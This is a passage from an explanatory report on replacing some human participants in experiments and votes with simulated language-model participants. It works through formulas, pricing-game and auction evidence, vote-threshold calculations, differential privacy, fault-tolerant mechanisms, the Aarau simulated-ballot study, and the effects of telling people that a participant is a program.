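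These are the most encouraging results on transfer, because the final mechanisms were new and were tested on people. They show that the simulated players were good enough for choosing a mechanism, which doesn't require predicting the exact level of contributions. The networks had learned from people playing the same basic game, and only the way of distributing money changed, so a language model that has seen no human data from the game faces a harder test. A designer copying this approach needs human participants twice, first to train the simulated players and then to test the resulting mechanism.

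## Replacing part of a group: how the remaining people respond

When someone drops out of a group experiment, the experimenter can continue with a simulated participant in their place. The remaining people respond to what the simulated participant does, and then to each other's responses. As a result, replacing one person in a group of four usually doesn't move the outcome a quarter of the way from the all-human result to the all-simulated one.

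### A formula for the shift

Suppose each person in a large group plays $\alpha+bA$, where $A$ is the group's average action. Economists call the actions strategic complements if $b$ is positive, so that people do more when others do more, and strategic substitutes if $b$ is negative, so that people do less when others do more. Prices are often complements, because a firm usually wants to cut its price when its rivals cut theirs. Production levels are often substitutes, because a firm gains less from producing more when its rivals already produce a lot.

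When only people play, they all choose the same action, $A_0=\alpha/(1-b)$. With $\alpha=10$ and $b=0.8$, for example, everyone plays 50. Now let copies replace a share $s$ of the group, and let each copy play $A_0+d$ whatever the others do, where $d$ is its error. The new average satisfies

$$A=(1-s)(\alpha+bA)+s(A_0+d).$$

Because $\alpha=(1-b)A_0$, this simplifies to

$$A-A_0=\frac{sd}{1-(1-s)b}.$$

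The numerator is the copies' direct effect on the average. The denominator accounts for people's reactions to this effect, their reactions to those reactions, and so on. The table shows the shift in the average when $d=10$.

| Share replaced | Complements, $b=0.8$ | No reaction, $b=0$ | Substitutes, $b=-0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 8.33 | 5 | 3.57 |
| 75% | 9.38 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
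| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The effect is proportional to the share of people replaced only in the middle column. With complements, replacing a quarter of the group produces almost two thirds of the full effect, because the remaining people raise their own actions by 5. With substitutes, they lower their actions by 1.25, which cancels part of the copies' error. Multiplying the shift at a 25% share by four would therefore predict a shift of 25 for full replacement with complements and 6.25 with substitutes, but the correct figure is 10 in both cases.

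The reactions also take time. If people respond to the previous round's average, replacing a quarter of the group shifts the average by 2.5 in the first round, whatever the value of $b$. With complements, the shift grows to 4.0 in the second round, 4.9 in the third and eventually 6.25. With substitutes, it falls to 1.0, rises to 1.9 and eventually settles at 1.56. The proportional mix would therefore look correct in a one-round test.

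The effect is even less proportional in small groups. In a group of four where each person responds to the average of the other three, replacing one person with a copy shifts the group's average by 6.8 with complements and 1.2 with substitutes.

Most simulated participants do respond to others, though not always as strongly as people do. Let $c$ be the slope of the copies' response, and let $e$ be their error when the group plays at its usual level. Then

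$$A-A_0=\frac{se}{1-(1-s)b-sc}.$$

The shift is proportional to the share replaced only if $c=b$. In Teo's public goods experiments, one version of Qwen 2.5 (2024) had a slope of about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for human conditional cooperators. If a copy with that slope gave 4 tokens too much when playing among people, replacing the whole group would raise the average by 5.7 tokens. Replacing a quarter of the group would raise it by 2.1 tokens, compared with 1.4 if the shift were proportional.

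### Naive and sophisticated players

Economists studied mixed groups like this long before language models were used as participants. In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989) compared how much "sophisticated" participants, who form good expectations, and "naive" ones, who don't, affect an economy's overall behaviour. They found that naive participants have a disproportionate effect when actions are complements.

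Fehr and Tyran (2005) explain the reasoning in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*. Suppose something happens that should lower all prices, but naive firms keep theirs high. If prices are complements, a sophisticated firm that foresees this will also keep its price fairly high, which adds to the naive firms' error. If prices are substitutes, the sophisticated firm will cut its price by more than it otherwise would, which offsets the error. The copies in the first formula are like the naive firms, because they do not adjust and everyone else does.

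Similar results hold in models of a whole economy. In *Bounded Rationality and Strategic Complementarity in a Macroeconomic Model* (1996), Bomfim and Diebold found that small departures from rational expectations have only small effects by themselves but larger effects when actions are complements. In *Rational Expectations in the Aggregate* (1989), Haltiwanger and Waldman compared an economy in which everyone's expectations are correct with one in which they are correct only on average, and found that the two typically reach different equilibria. A set of copies whose beliefs match people's on average could therefore still change the outcome.

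### Eleven rounds or two

Fehr and Tyran turned the theory into a game in which four players set prices simultaneously in each round. A player's payoff depends on their own price, the average price of the other three, and a number the experimenters call the money supply. Halfway through, the experimenters announce a cut in the money supply and hand out new payoff tables. The cut lowers equilibrium prices but leaves real equilibrium payoffs unchanged, so players would move to the new prices immediately if they all expected each other to adjust.

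Fehr and Tyran calculate how long a simulated group of four players takes to return to equilibrium when each player chooses the best price given what they expect. Three of the players are adaptive, meaning that they expect the others' average price to be the same as in the last round. The fourth is rational and correctly foresees what the other three will do. This group stays out of equilibrium for 11 rounds when prices are complements, but returns to it in 2 rounds when they are substitutes. If all four players are adaptive, the return takes 12 rounds in both cases. Replacing one adaptive player with a rational one therefore shortens the return to equilibrium by ten rounds with substitutes, but by only one with complements.

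The payoff functions in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Fehr and Tyran, 2007) show why. In this version of the game, the equilibrium average falls from 25 to 12.5, and each group has two types of player with slightly different best prices. With complements, the three adaptive players choose 21, 21 and 25 in the first round after the cut. The rational player's best price is then about 23, only slightly below the 25 an adaptive player of the same type would choose, so the average falls only to 22.5, compared with 23 for four adaptive players.

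With substitutes, the adaptive players expect high prices and respond with very low ones (1, 1 and 3). The rational player foresees this and chooses 23, which makes the average 7. With four adaptive players, it would have been 2. The average rises to about 14 in the next round, and the group is in equilibrium the round after that.

A group with one person and three simulated participants could work in much the same way. If the simulated participants expect each round to be like the last, a person who recognizes this can correct the outcome almost immediately when actions are substitutes, but can do very little when they are complements.

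### What people did in the pricing game

Fehr and Tyran then had 76 students in Zurich play the game for 30 rounds, with the cut after round 15. In ten groups, a student's best price rose by one unit for each unit increase in the others' average, except close to equilibrium, where it stayed the same. In nine other groups, it fell by one unit instead. The two versions had the same equilibrium and equilibrium payoffs, and a forecast error of a given size reduced a student's payoff equally in both. Students also forecast the others' average price. The table shows the results after the cut.

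| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price minus equilibrium, first round | +6.6 | −1.2 |
| Average expectation minus equilibrium, first round | +8.0 | +0.9 |
| Players at exactly the equilibrium price, first round | 23% | 67% |
| Rounds in which prices differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

In both versions, more than 80% of choices were exactly the best price given what the student expected, so the difference came from expectations. With complements, many students expected the others to stay near the old price and stayed near it themselves.

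The theory predicted the direction of this difference, but it assumes that the same share of players is naive in both versions. Fehr and Tyran found that no single share could explain both results. With substitutes, the simulation closest to the students' prices had one adaptive player out of four. With complements, the closest simulation started from the students' first-round prices and made all four players adaptive from then on.

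They suggest that people forecast better when bad forecasts are easier to notice and cost more. In the simulated groups with three adaptive players, one type of adaptive player would be wrong about the others' average price by 2 units with complements and by 17 with substitutes. A player who is wrong by 17 is much more likely to notice and change how they form expectations.

The formula assumes that $b$ is fixed and can be measured in all-human groups, but people may respond differently once copies join them. Large, obvious errors by a copy could make people think harder about what it will do next, while small errors could influence their choices without their noticing.

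### One person and three programs

The earlier paper *Does Money Illusion Matter?* (Fehr and Tyran, 2000) reports an experiment that included groups in which programs replaced three of the four players. Each player's best price rose with the others' average price, and a cut in the money supply lowered the equilibrium average price from 18 to 6. Some participants received payoff tables in real terms, while others received nominal tables and had to divide each payoff by the others' average price to find its real value. People who skip this step may think that high prices make everyone better off, a mistake economists call money illusion.

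The programs always chose the best price given what the person chose. Each person received a sheet listing the programs' average price for every price the person might set, so they didn't have to guess how the programs would respond. 46 people played with programs, and 84 people played in 21 all-human groups. The table shows how far above equilibrium people's prices were, on average, in the first round after the cut.

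| | Real tables | Nominal tables |
|---|---|---|
| One person with three programs | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Four people | 3.1 | 7.1 |

With nominal tables, 80% of the people who played with programs chose the equilibrium price immediately, compared with about 12% in the all-human groups, where prices stayed significantly above equilibrium for twelve rounds. Most people could evidently work out the equilibrium price but didn't trust the others to do so. Because prices were complements, this was a good reason to keep their own price high.

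In this experiment, people's average error fell from 7.1 in all-human groups to 2.0 when the other three players were programs. A proportional mix doesn't account for this change because it assumes that people play the same way in both. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the programs' prices and how much from telling people about the programs (discussed in a later section). The programs also weren't designed to imitate people. Programs that kept their prices high after the cut, as people did, would probably have kept the remaining person's price high too.

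Replacement can also affect which equilibrium a group reaches. Fehr and Tyran describe a version of the game with two stable equilibria, one of which gives everyone a higher real payoff. With nominal tables, all-human groups slowly moved to the worse equilibrium. A few players tried to move their groups towards the better one by setting very low prices, but this was expensive and they gave up. But almost everyone who played with rational programs eventually learned to play the better equilibrium. In a game like this, one more copy could move a group from one equilibrium to the other, and a formula based on small shifts around the old equilibrium would not predict the change.

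### How well the pricing results hold up

Later experiments support the idea that players' responses to each other matter, but contradict parts of Fehr and Tyran's explanation. In *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, Petersen and Winn (2014) built on the design with nominal payoff tables and found no evidence that people preferred high nominal payoffs to high real ones. They attributed most of the slow adjustment to the difficulty of the task, and found that how long the adjustment takes depends mainly on people's best responses to each other.

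A more serious problem for the comparison between complements and substitutes is that the payoff tables may have drawn people's attention to particular prices. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) changed which prices stood out in the tables, which reduced the gap in initial adjustment between the two versions by 59%. The rest of the gap seems to arise because participants considered fewer prices worth choosing when prices were substitutes. The effect therefore still runs in the same direction, but its size in the original experiment is probably a poor guide to other games.

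In most of these experiments, everyone also had the same amount of practice. Cooper, Schneider and Waldman (2017), in *Limited rationality and the strategic environment*, added repeated changes to the payoffs and a regular inflow of inexperienced players. Both can considerably slow the approach to equilibrium, and perhaps prevent it. Cooper and colleagues (2020) found that newcomers slow adjustment in Fehr and Tyran's pricing game when prices are complements, although groups recovered from later changes faster than in the earlier study. A language model that starts each session with no memory of previous ones is in some ways always a newcomer, so people who have learned to adjust quickly might slow down again when they play with it.

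### Markets where a minority can set the price

In asset markets, a few well-informed traders can sometimes correct everyone else's mistakes. Fehr and Tyran review an experiment by Brian Kluger and Steve Wyatt in which traders had to solve a well-known probability puzzle to value an asset correctly. Prices were usually close to the correct value when at least two of the six traders in a market understood the puzzle, which happened in only a quarter of the markets. In a market with exactly two such traders, replacing one of them with a simulated trader that makes the usual mistake could change the price a great deal, while replacing one of the other four might not change it at all.

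The direction of a copy's error can also matter. In another experiment they review, by Ananda Ganguly, John Kagel and Donald Moser, an asset paid 500 francs if a company succeeded and 50 if it failed. Traders knew how likely success was in general and saw a forecast that was right 80% of the time. Most relied too much on the forecast and too little on the general likelihood.

When the forecast predicted success but success was unlikely, these traders valued the asset at about 410 francs, although it was worth only about 235. Market prices were much closer to 410 than to 235. The traders who knew better could sell the units they owned but not borrowed ones, so they soon had no way to push the price down.

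When success was likely but the forecast predicted failure, the same mistake led traders to value the asset at 140 francs instead of about 314. Prices were much closer to the correct value in this case, because each trader had enough cash to buy every unit on the market. In a market with these rules, people would correct the price by buying from simulated traders that undervalue the asset, but could do little to lower the price if simulated traders overvalue it.

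### When people have no reason to respond

If each person has a policy that is best whatever the others do, a copy's errors give people no reason to change their own behaviour. A second-price auction is an example. The table covers an auction with five bidders whose values are spread evenly between £0 and £100, assuming that people bid their true values and each copy bids 20% below its value. It compares the average price with a straight line between the all-human and all-simulated results.

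| Copies among five bidders | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price (£) | 66.7 | 63.8 | 60.9 | 58.1 | 55.5 | 53.3 |
| Straight line (£) | 66.7 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 56.0 | 53.3 |

The straight line is off by at most about 60p. There is some error even though nobody reacts, because the price is the second-highest bid and not an average. In a vote, the result can be much further from a straight line, because one extra ballot can either change the outcome or have no effect.

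As in the earlier auction with Ana, Ben and Cleo, a researcher could estimate these effects from recorded human bids. But real bidders may react to the copies. For example, if they bid higher after losing to an aggressive copy, later auctions in the same session will not match the table. In a first-price auction, the best bid depends on what the others bid, so people have a reason to respond to the copies from the start.

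### Passing beside people and failing among copies

A copy can also do well in a group of people but badly in a group of copies, because the people keep its behaviour close to normal. Suppose everyone in a public goods game contributes 60 tokens in the first round. In each later round, each person gives 95% of the group's average from the previous round, and each copy gives 90%. The average contribution in the tenth round is as follows:

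| Copies in a group of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution in round ten | 37.8 | 33.6 | 29.7 | 26.3 | 23.2 |
| Difference from people | 0 | 4.2 | 8.1 | 11.5 | 14.6 |

With a margin of 5 tokens, one copy in a group of four is acceptable, but two or more are not. The copy follows the same policy in every column. After a round with an average of 60 tokens, it gives 54 where a person gives 57, a difference few experiments could detect. But this difference lowers the next round's average, and everyone then responds to that lower average, so the average falls faster when there are more copies.

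A copy that has learned only to repeat the group's last average shows this even more clearly. A group of three people and one such copy contributes 42.5 tokens in round ten, 4.7 more than people alone and still within the margin. Four such copies contribute 60 tokens in every round because none of them starts the decline. The copy in the mixed group lowers its contributions only because the people do, although it appears to have learned that contributions fall over time.

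By the second formula, the same warning applies to groups that have settled down. Suppose people respond to the average with a slope of 0.8, copies respond with a slope of 0.95, and a copy playing among people is off by 1 token. Replacing a quarter of the group shifts the average by 1.5 tokens, but replacing everyone shifts it by 20. Small errors in the slope matter most when the slope is close to 1, because each copy then passes on nearly all of the others' errors.

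### Which shares to test

In both formulas, the shift grows with the share replaced, as long as the group's behavior stabilizes at every share. If all games worked like this, a designer could test the largest share they planned to use and assume that any smaller share would give a result at least as close to the human one.

Full replacement can succeed where partial replacement fails. In the earlier example, people all drive on the left and copies all drive on the right, so nobody crashes in an all-human or all-simulated population. If a quarter of the drivers are copies and drivers meet at random, 37.5% of meetings are between a person and a copy. If half are copies, the figure is 50%. The same could happen whenever people and copies have each settled on their own way of coordinating, such as taking turns in a different order. A test of full replacement therefore can't replace a test with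 mixed groups.

A designer should test the exact share of copies they intend to use. If the share will vary, for example because copies fill in for people who drop out, it makes sense to test the smallest share, the largest and one near the middle. The smallest is included because a few copies may have influence out of proportion to their number. With complements and a slope of 0.8, replacing 5% of a large group with copies that are off by 10 shifts the average by about 2.1, four times as much as a proportional mix would.

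Each share of copies needs its own equivalence test against all-human groups. With about 275 groups in each arm, as in the earlier example, the arm with one copy per group needs another 825 people, the arm with two needs 550 and the arm with three needs 275. At £2.50 each, the three mixed arms would add about £4,100 to the cost of the all-human groups. A designer who will only replace one person can skip the arms with two and three copies, but will have no evidence about what happens if a second person drops out.

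The tests should also look at the remaining people separately. In the example with substitutes, replacing a quarter of the group shifts the average by only 1.56, which might pass. But the copies are off by 10, and the people have lowered their own actions by 1.25 to compensate. If the experiment is about people's behaviour or earnings, that change in their actions matters, and the group average doesn't show it. Test sessions should be as long as those the designer will eventually run, because in the contribution example the gap between people alone and a group with one copy keeps growing for several rounds after round ten. In round eighteen, people alone would average 25.1 tokens and a group with one copy would average 20.0, a difference just outside the margin.

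## Replacing some voters: how many can be simulated before the result changes

In a pricing game or a public goods game, each additional simulated copy shifts the group's average a little more. A vote has a threshold, so replacing a few more voters usually leaves the result unchanged but occasionally reverses it. The number of voters a designer can replace therefore depends on both how close the vote is and how accurate the copies are.

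### A vote of 10,000

Suppose 10,000 people vote on a proposal, and each independently votes yes with probability 50%. The number of yes votes averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.5\times0.5}=50$. If a coin toss settles ties, yes wins half the time.

If copies replace 1,000 of these people and each copy votes yes with probability 55%, the copies cast 50 more yes votes on average than the people they replace would. That is one standard deviation of the yes total, so yes wins 84% of the time. A researcher who compared the copies with 400 real voters would miss this five-point lean about half the time.

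If 55% of people support the proposal, the same replacement doesn't change the result. Yes averages 5,500 votes, ten standard deviations above half, so it is practically certain to win with or without 50 extra votes. It would still win if the copies leaned five points towards no.

More generally, let $n$ be the number of voters, $p$ people's support for the proposal, $k$ the number of copies and $b$ their lean. When support is near one half,

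$$\Pr(\text{yes wins})\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{n(p-\tfrac12)+kb}{\tfrac12\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed variable is less than $z$ standard deviations above its average. In an evenly split vote, the copies matter once the votes they add, $kb$, are comparable to half the square root of the electorate. The table shows what happens when copies with a five-point lean replace a tenth of an evenly split electorate.

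| Voters | Copies | Votes added | Standard deviation | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 16 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 84% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 158 | 99.9% |

When a fixed share of voters is replaced, the added votes grow in proportion to the electorate, but the random variation grows only with its square root. To keep the chance of a yes result below 55%, a designer could replace about 125 voters out of 10,000, or 1.3%, but about 1,250 out of a million, or 0.13%.

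Real votes are less predictable than independent coin flips, because news or a good campaign can move many people at once. If support could easily turn out three points higher or lower than expected, the yes count has a standard deviation of about 300 votes, and the extra 50 votes raise the chance of yes only from 50% to 57%. The copies are just as biased, but the result is less often close enough for 50 votes to change it.

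Copies can also decide a vote without leaning either way on average. Suppose all 1,000 copies vote yes in half of all elections and no in the other half. Each time, they shift the count by 500 votes from an even split, which is about ten times the standard deviation of the 9,000 human votes. In an evenly split electorate, the side the copies vote for would win practically every time.

### How large a lean to expect

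In September 2026, the Pew Research Center tested whether simulated respondents could reproduce the results of its US opinion polls. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) conclude "not really". In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, the part of the study on overall accuracy, Smith (2026) reports that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Such near-unanimity is a particular danger in a vote, because when the real electorate is divided, simulated voters could favor one side by tens of points more than real voters do.

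The polling company Verasight, which has an interest in the result because it sells surveys of real people, has published figures for errors of this kind. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a vote, adding more simulated voters with the same lean would distort the result more.

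Suppose 52% of people support a proposal and the copies lean towards no. If $p$ is the share of people in support and $b$ is the copies' lean, the expected result changes once the share of voters replaced exceeds $(p-\tfrac12)/|b|$. That threshold is about 95% of voters for a lean of 2.1 points, but only 16% for a lean of 12.8 points. The system did best on questions that pollsters ask often, whereas a local ballot measure is usually a new question.

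Copies can also match the population's overall result while misrepresenting the people they replace. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* cites an earlier test where overall results on familiar political questions were within four points, but errors for subgroups averaged ten points and reached 30 for the smallest. For example, suppose half of the 10,000 voters belong to a group with 60% support and half to a group with 40%. The copies exaggerate this difference, voting yes 75% of the time for the first group and 25% for the second. If they replace 500 people from each group, the errors cancel on average. If they replace 200 from the first group and 800 from the second, yes loses 90 votes on average, and its chance of winning falls from 50% to about 3%. The second case is more realistic because people who don't vote are rarely a random sample.

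### Counting the human ballots first

A simple precaution is to count the human ballots separately. Suppose 9,000 people and 1,000 copies vote. If one side leads by more than 1,000 among the human ballots, the 1,000 people whom the copies replaced could not have changed the result, however they voted. This assumes that the remaining people vote as they would have without the copies.

With 55% support, the lead among 9,000 people averages 900 votes, so the check would usually fail even though copies with a five-point lean are harmless. With 56% support, the average lead is 1,080. The check is strict because it allows for all the missing people voting the same way. It can't help with close votes, where a designer has to change the mechanism instead.

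### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one report by making the outcome partly random. Computer scientists developed it to prevent anyone from working out a person's data from published results. A mechanism is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one report multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Changing $k$ reports one after another applies this limit $k$ times. If $P(S)$ is the probability of the outcomes $S$ with people and $P'(S)$ the probability after copies replace $k$ of them, then

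$$P'(S)\le e^{k\varepsilon}P(S).$$

This holds whatever the copies do, even if they coordinate, provided the other reports stay the same. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and ten copies, the factor is 1.105. An outcome's chance can then rise from 1% to at most about 1.1%, and a side's chance of winning can rise from 50% to at most 55%. With 100 copies, the factor is 2.72 and the two limits are 2.7% and 82%. With 1,000 copies, the factor is about 22,000, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

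To make a majority vote private in this sense, the organiser can add a random number, positive or negative, to the yes count. The standard method draws this number from a Laplace distribution, and its average size is $1/\varepsilon$, or 100 votes in the example. Adding it sometimes makes the wrong side win. A proposal with 5,100 of 10,000 votes would lose 18% of the time, and one with 5,500 about 0.3% of the time.

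The noise reduces the copies' influence by more than the formula guarantees. In the evenly split vote, the 1,000 copies with a five-point lean would raise the chance of yes to about 67% instead of 84%. But to guarantee a factor of 1.105 against 1,000 copies, the organiser would need $\varepsilon=0.0001$, with noise averaging 10,000 votes. The result would then be almost random, and a proposal with 55% of the vote would lose 48% of the time.

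Privacy also affects people's incentives. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) credits Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar with the observation that private mechanisms are approximately truthful, because a lie hardly changes the outcome. According to *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013), a participant can gain at most about $2\varepsilon$ by lying, which is 0.02 in the example if payoffs range from 0 to 1. But every other report is nearly as good as the truth, so people have little reason to think carefully about their answers. Later researchers modified some of these mechanisms to make truth-telling strictly better than lying, but the modified versions were no longer differentially private and so lost the guarantee about replaced voters. David Xiao then designed a mechanism that makes truth-telling strictly better and is still differentially private.

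Some mechanisms satisfy only a weaker condition, which allows the limit to be exceeded by a small probability $\delta$. *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* (2014) proves that this allowance grows faster than the number of changed reports, for a version of the condition that accounts for uncertainty about other people's reports. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the allowance for 100 changed reports is 171 times the allowance for one.

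### Fault-tolerant mechanisms

In *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, Eliaz (2002) asked whether a mechanism can produce the right outcome when up to $k$ participants behave unpredictably and nobody knows who they are. He calls these participants faulty and makes no assumption about what they do, so the theory covers simulated participants with any kind of error.

His solution sets two conditions. First, each remaining person's action must be their best one whatever the faulty participants do, as long as the other people act as the solution prescribes. Second, the outcome must still be right when up to $k$ participants deviate. A second-price auction meets the first condition but not the second, because a single faulty bidder can bid above everyone's value and win the item in place of the person who values it most.

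Eliaz proves that such a mechanism exists when there are at least three participants, $k$ is less than $n/2-1$, and the rule for choosing the right outcome meets two conditions:

- If all participants but one rank an outcome at the top, the rule must allow it.
- If a change in preferences makes an outcome $c$ wrong, there must be an alternative $b$ that more than $k$ people originally ranked no higher than $c$, and at least one of them must now prefer $b$.

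Majority rule between two options satisfies both, so in theory 10,000 voters could tolerate 4,998 faulty ones. With seven voters, the limit is two.

In the mechanism Eliaz uses for the proof, everyone reports the preferences of all participants and proposes an outcome that is right for those preferences. With seven participants and up to two faulty ones, any five who make the same report determine the outcome. If only four agree, the other three can overrule them by agreeing on an alternative that, according to the majority's report, none of the three prefers. They would have no reason to insist on such an alternative unless the majority had misreported their preferences. In all other cases, whoever names the highest number chooses the outcome, which makes persistent disagreement unstable.

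The main limitation is that participants must know one another's preferences, including those of the people whom copies have replaced. The members of a small committee might know how an absent member would have voted, but the residents of a city don't. The organiser must also know an upper limit on the number of faulty participants. The mechanism can also have other equilibria with wrong outcomes, in which people coordinate on a false report because each expects nobody to be faulty. Eliaz argues that these equilibria are fragile but does not rule them out.

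### Simulated ballots in Aarau

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2026), in *Generative AI voting*, studied what happens when language models vote on behalf of people who don't vote. Their main case is a 2023 participatory budgeting vote in which residents of Aarau, Switzerland, decided how to spend 50,000 francs. Each of the 1,703 voters distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects, most of which cost between 500 and 25,000 francs.

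The study compares several ways of choosing which projects to fund. The usual one, called utilitarian greedy in the study, funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Equal shares, which Aarau used, gives each voter an equal part of the budget, about 29 francs here, and funds a project if its supporters' money covers the cost. A 500-franc project therefore needs at least 18 supporters, and a 25,000-franc project at least 852. Phragmén's rule also aims to represent voters in proportion to their numbers.

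Nobody knows how real abstainers would have voted, so Majumdar and colleagues used 252 people who had voted and completed surveys before and after. Of these, 126 had little civic engagement, 115 had weak digital skills and 106 had low trust in institutions, all traits typical of abstainers. The researchers removed some or all of the ballots from one of these groups, then replaced between 25% and 100% of the missing ballots with simulated ones. The models received each person's demographic details, political views and survey answers about the kinds of project they supported. The six models included GPT-3, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. The researchers collected the ballots in 2023 and 2025.

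To measure the benefit, they first calculated how closely each set of winners matched the result with all human ballots, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $C_0$ is this consistency without the abstainers and $C_1$ the consistency after adding simulated ballots, the recovery is

$$\frac{C_1-C_0}{1-C_0}.$$

For example, if losing the abstainers lowers consistency to 0.8 and simulated ballots raise it to 0.9, the recovery is 50%. As a control, the researchers did the same with random groups of voters of the same size.

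Consistency recovered substantially once simulated ballots replaced more than half of the missing ones. With equal shares and GPT-3.5, simulating 94 of the 126 less engaged voters' ballots recovered up to 50% more consistency than simulating ballots for randomly chosen voters. The advantage was about 40% for people with weak digital skills and 25% for those with low trust. Simulated ballots were no more effective for voters who did not resemble abstainers than for random voters.

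These percentages describe very small differences in the results. For the less engaged voters, the simulated ballots corrected two projects, compared with an average of 1.34 in the random groups. Across the three types of abstainer, the average advantage was 0.71 projects under equal shares and 0.47 under the usual rule. With so few projects, some of the advantage could be due to chance. Simulated ballots for likely abstainers also did worse than those for random voters in 2 of 17 districts under equal shares and in 7 of 17 under the usual rule.

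The voting rule mattered more than the quality of the individual ballots. Across the models, simulated ballots matched people's own by less than 6% on average, yet when models replaced voters, the winners under equal shares and Phragmén's rule were about 70% consistent on average. That consistency was 31.6% higher than under the usual rule, or 22.8% higher when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners. Recovery was also about 7% higher under the two proportional rules.

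Equal shares is stable because cheap projects need few supporters, so they often win whichever voters take part. When a random half of the voters stayed away and nobody replaced them, an average of 1.9 projects changed under equal shares and 3.6 under the usual rule. In a separate survey vote on five hypothetical projects, leaving out the likely abstainers did not change the result under equal shares, so simulated ballots were not needed to correct it.

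The study also shows that models can predict most individual votes correctly and still lean toward one candidate overall. In samples of two-candidate votes from three US presidential elections, the models matched 84.5% of individual votes on average. When GPT-3.5 replaced every voter, the first-listed candidate gained 6.2 points in 2012 and 5.2 points in 2016, but lost 1.8 points in 2020. With GPT-4o mini, a 16-point lead in 2020 shrank to about 5 points. The winner in the sample never changed, but a shift that large would have erased a ten-point lead. Because GPT-3.5's lean changed direction between elections, a correction based on 2012 or 2016 would have made its 2020 result worse.

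None of the models dates from 2026. The conditions were also favourable, because the participants treated as abstainers had completed two surveys and the models were given the kinds of project these participants liked. Leaving out those preferences reduced the match more than leaving out any other information, and most real abstainers have answered no such survey. About 78% of the participants in the Aarau data leaned left, so the results may not carry over to a more divided electorate.

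### Everyone eligible or everyone who voted?

Majumdar and colleagues judge simulated ballots by whether they restore the result there would have been if everyone had voted. An organiser could instead check whether adding the simulated ballots preserves the result among the people who did vote. The same ballots can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 eligible people vote, and 52% of them vote yes. The other 4,000 would have voted yes 45% of the time, but their simulated copies vote yes 50% of the time.

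| Who counts | Yes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| People who voted | 52.0% | Yes |
| Everyone eligible, with perfect copies | 49.2% | No |
| People who voted, plus the actual copies | 51.2% | Yes |

Perfect copies would reverse the result among those who turned up, and the biased copies preserve it only because they misrepresent the people they replace.

The right comparison depends on the purpose of the vote. In a legally binding election, the people who turn up decide the result, and staying away can be a deliberate choice. Majumdar and colleagues therefore don't advocate replacing people who choose to abstain, and consider only those who want to take part but face some obstacle. If an organiser wants to know what all residents would choose, the right comparison is with how everyone eligible would vote. The same applies when someone drops out of an experiment, because the researcher wants the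 result the full group would have produced.

If the standard is the result that would occur if everyone eligible voted, the organiser should also compare using copies with simply leaving abstainers out. If a share $s$ of people abstain, leaving them out shifts the yes share from that result by $s$ times the difference in support between voters and abstainers. Adding copies shifts it by $s$ times the copies' lean. Copies therefore make the yes share more accurate only if their lean is smaller than that difference, whatever the turnout. In the example, the lean is five points and the difference is seven, so the copies help slightly, but not enough to produce the right winner. With the ten-point errors that Verasight found for subgroups, leaving the abstainers out would have been more accurate.

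## When people know that some participants are simulated

Even if a simulated participant acts exactly as the person it replaced would have after every history of play, it can change the outcome if people behave differently because they know or suspect that it is a program. The earlier sections covered only changes caused by the simulated participant acting differently from that person.

Suppose a perfect copy replaces one of four people in a public goods game, and the other three each give 5 tokens less because they know about the copy. If nobody reacts to anyone else's contributions, the group's average contribution falls by 3.75 tokens. If all four, including the copy, change their contribution by 0.6 tokens for each token of change in the group's last average, the average eventually falls by about 9.4 tokens. In this second case, the copy also gives less, as the person it replaced would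 have.

### Separating the action effect from the label effect

Let $Y(a,\ell)$ be the average outcome when one player is really $a$ and the others believe that this player is $\ell$, where each can be a person ($P$) or a copy ($C$). The change from an ordinary human group to a group with a disclosed copy has two parts:

$$Y(C,C)-Y(P,P)=\underbrace{[Y(C,P)-Y(P,P)]}_{\text{action effect}}+\underbrace{[Y(C,C)-Y(C,P)]}_{\text{label effect}}.$$

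For a perfect copy, the action effect is zero. An experiment in which everyone knows which participants are simulated measures only the sum of the two effects. To separate them, a researcher needs a crossed design that also includes copies people believe are human and, preferably, humans people believe are copies.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people each play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. About half had a human partner, and the rest played against S++, a learning program that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. In each group, the researchers told some participants truthfully whether their partner was a human or a program and told the others the opposite.

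People cooperated 46% of the time with the program and 41% with other people, whatever they believed about their partner. Believing that the partner was a program lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. If the two effects simply add up, the four cooperation rates are roughly these:

| | Believed to be human | Believed to be a program |
|---|---|---|
| **Human partner** | 46% | 36% |
| **Program as partner** | 51% | 41% |

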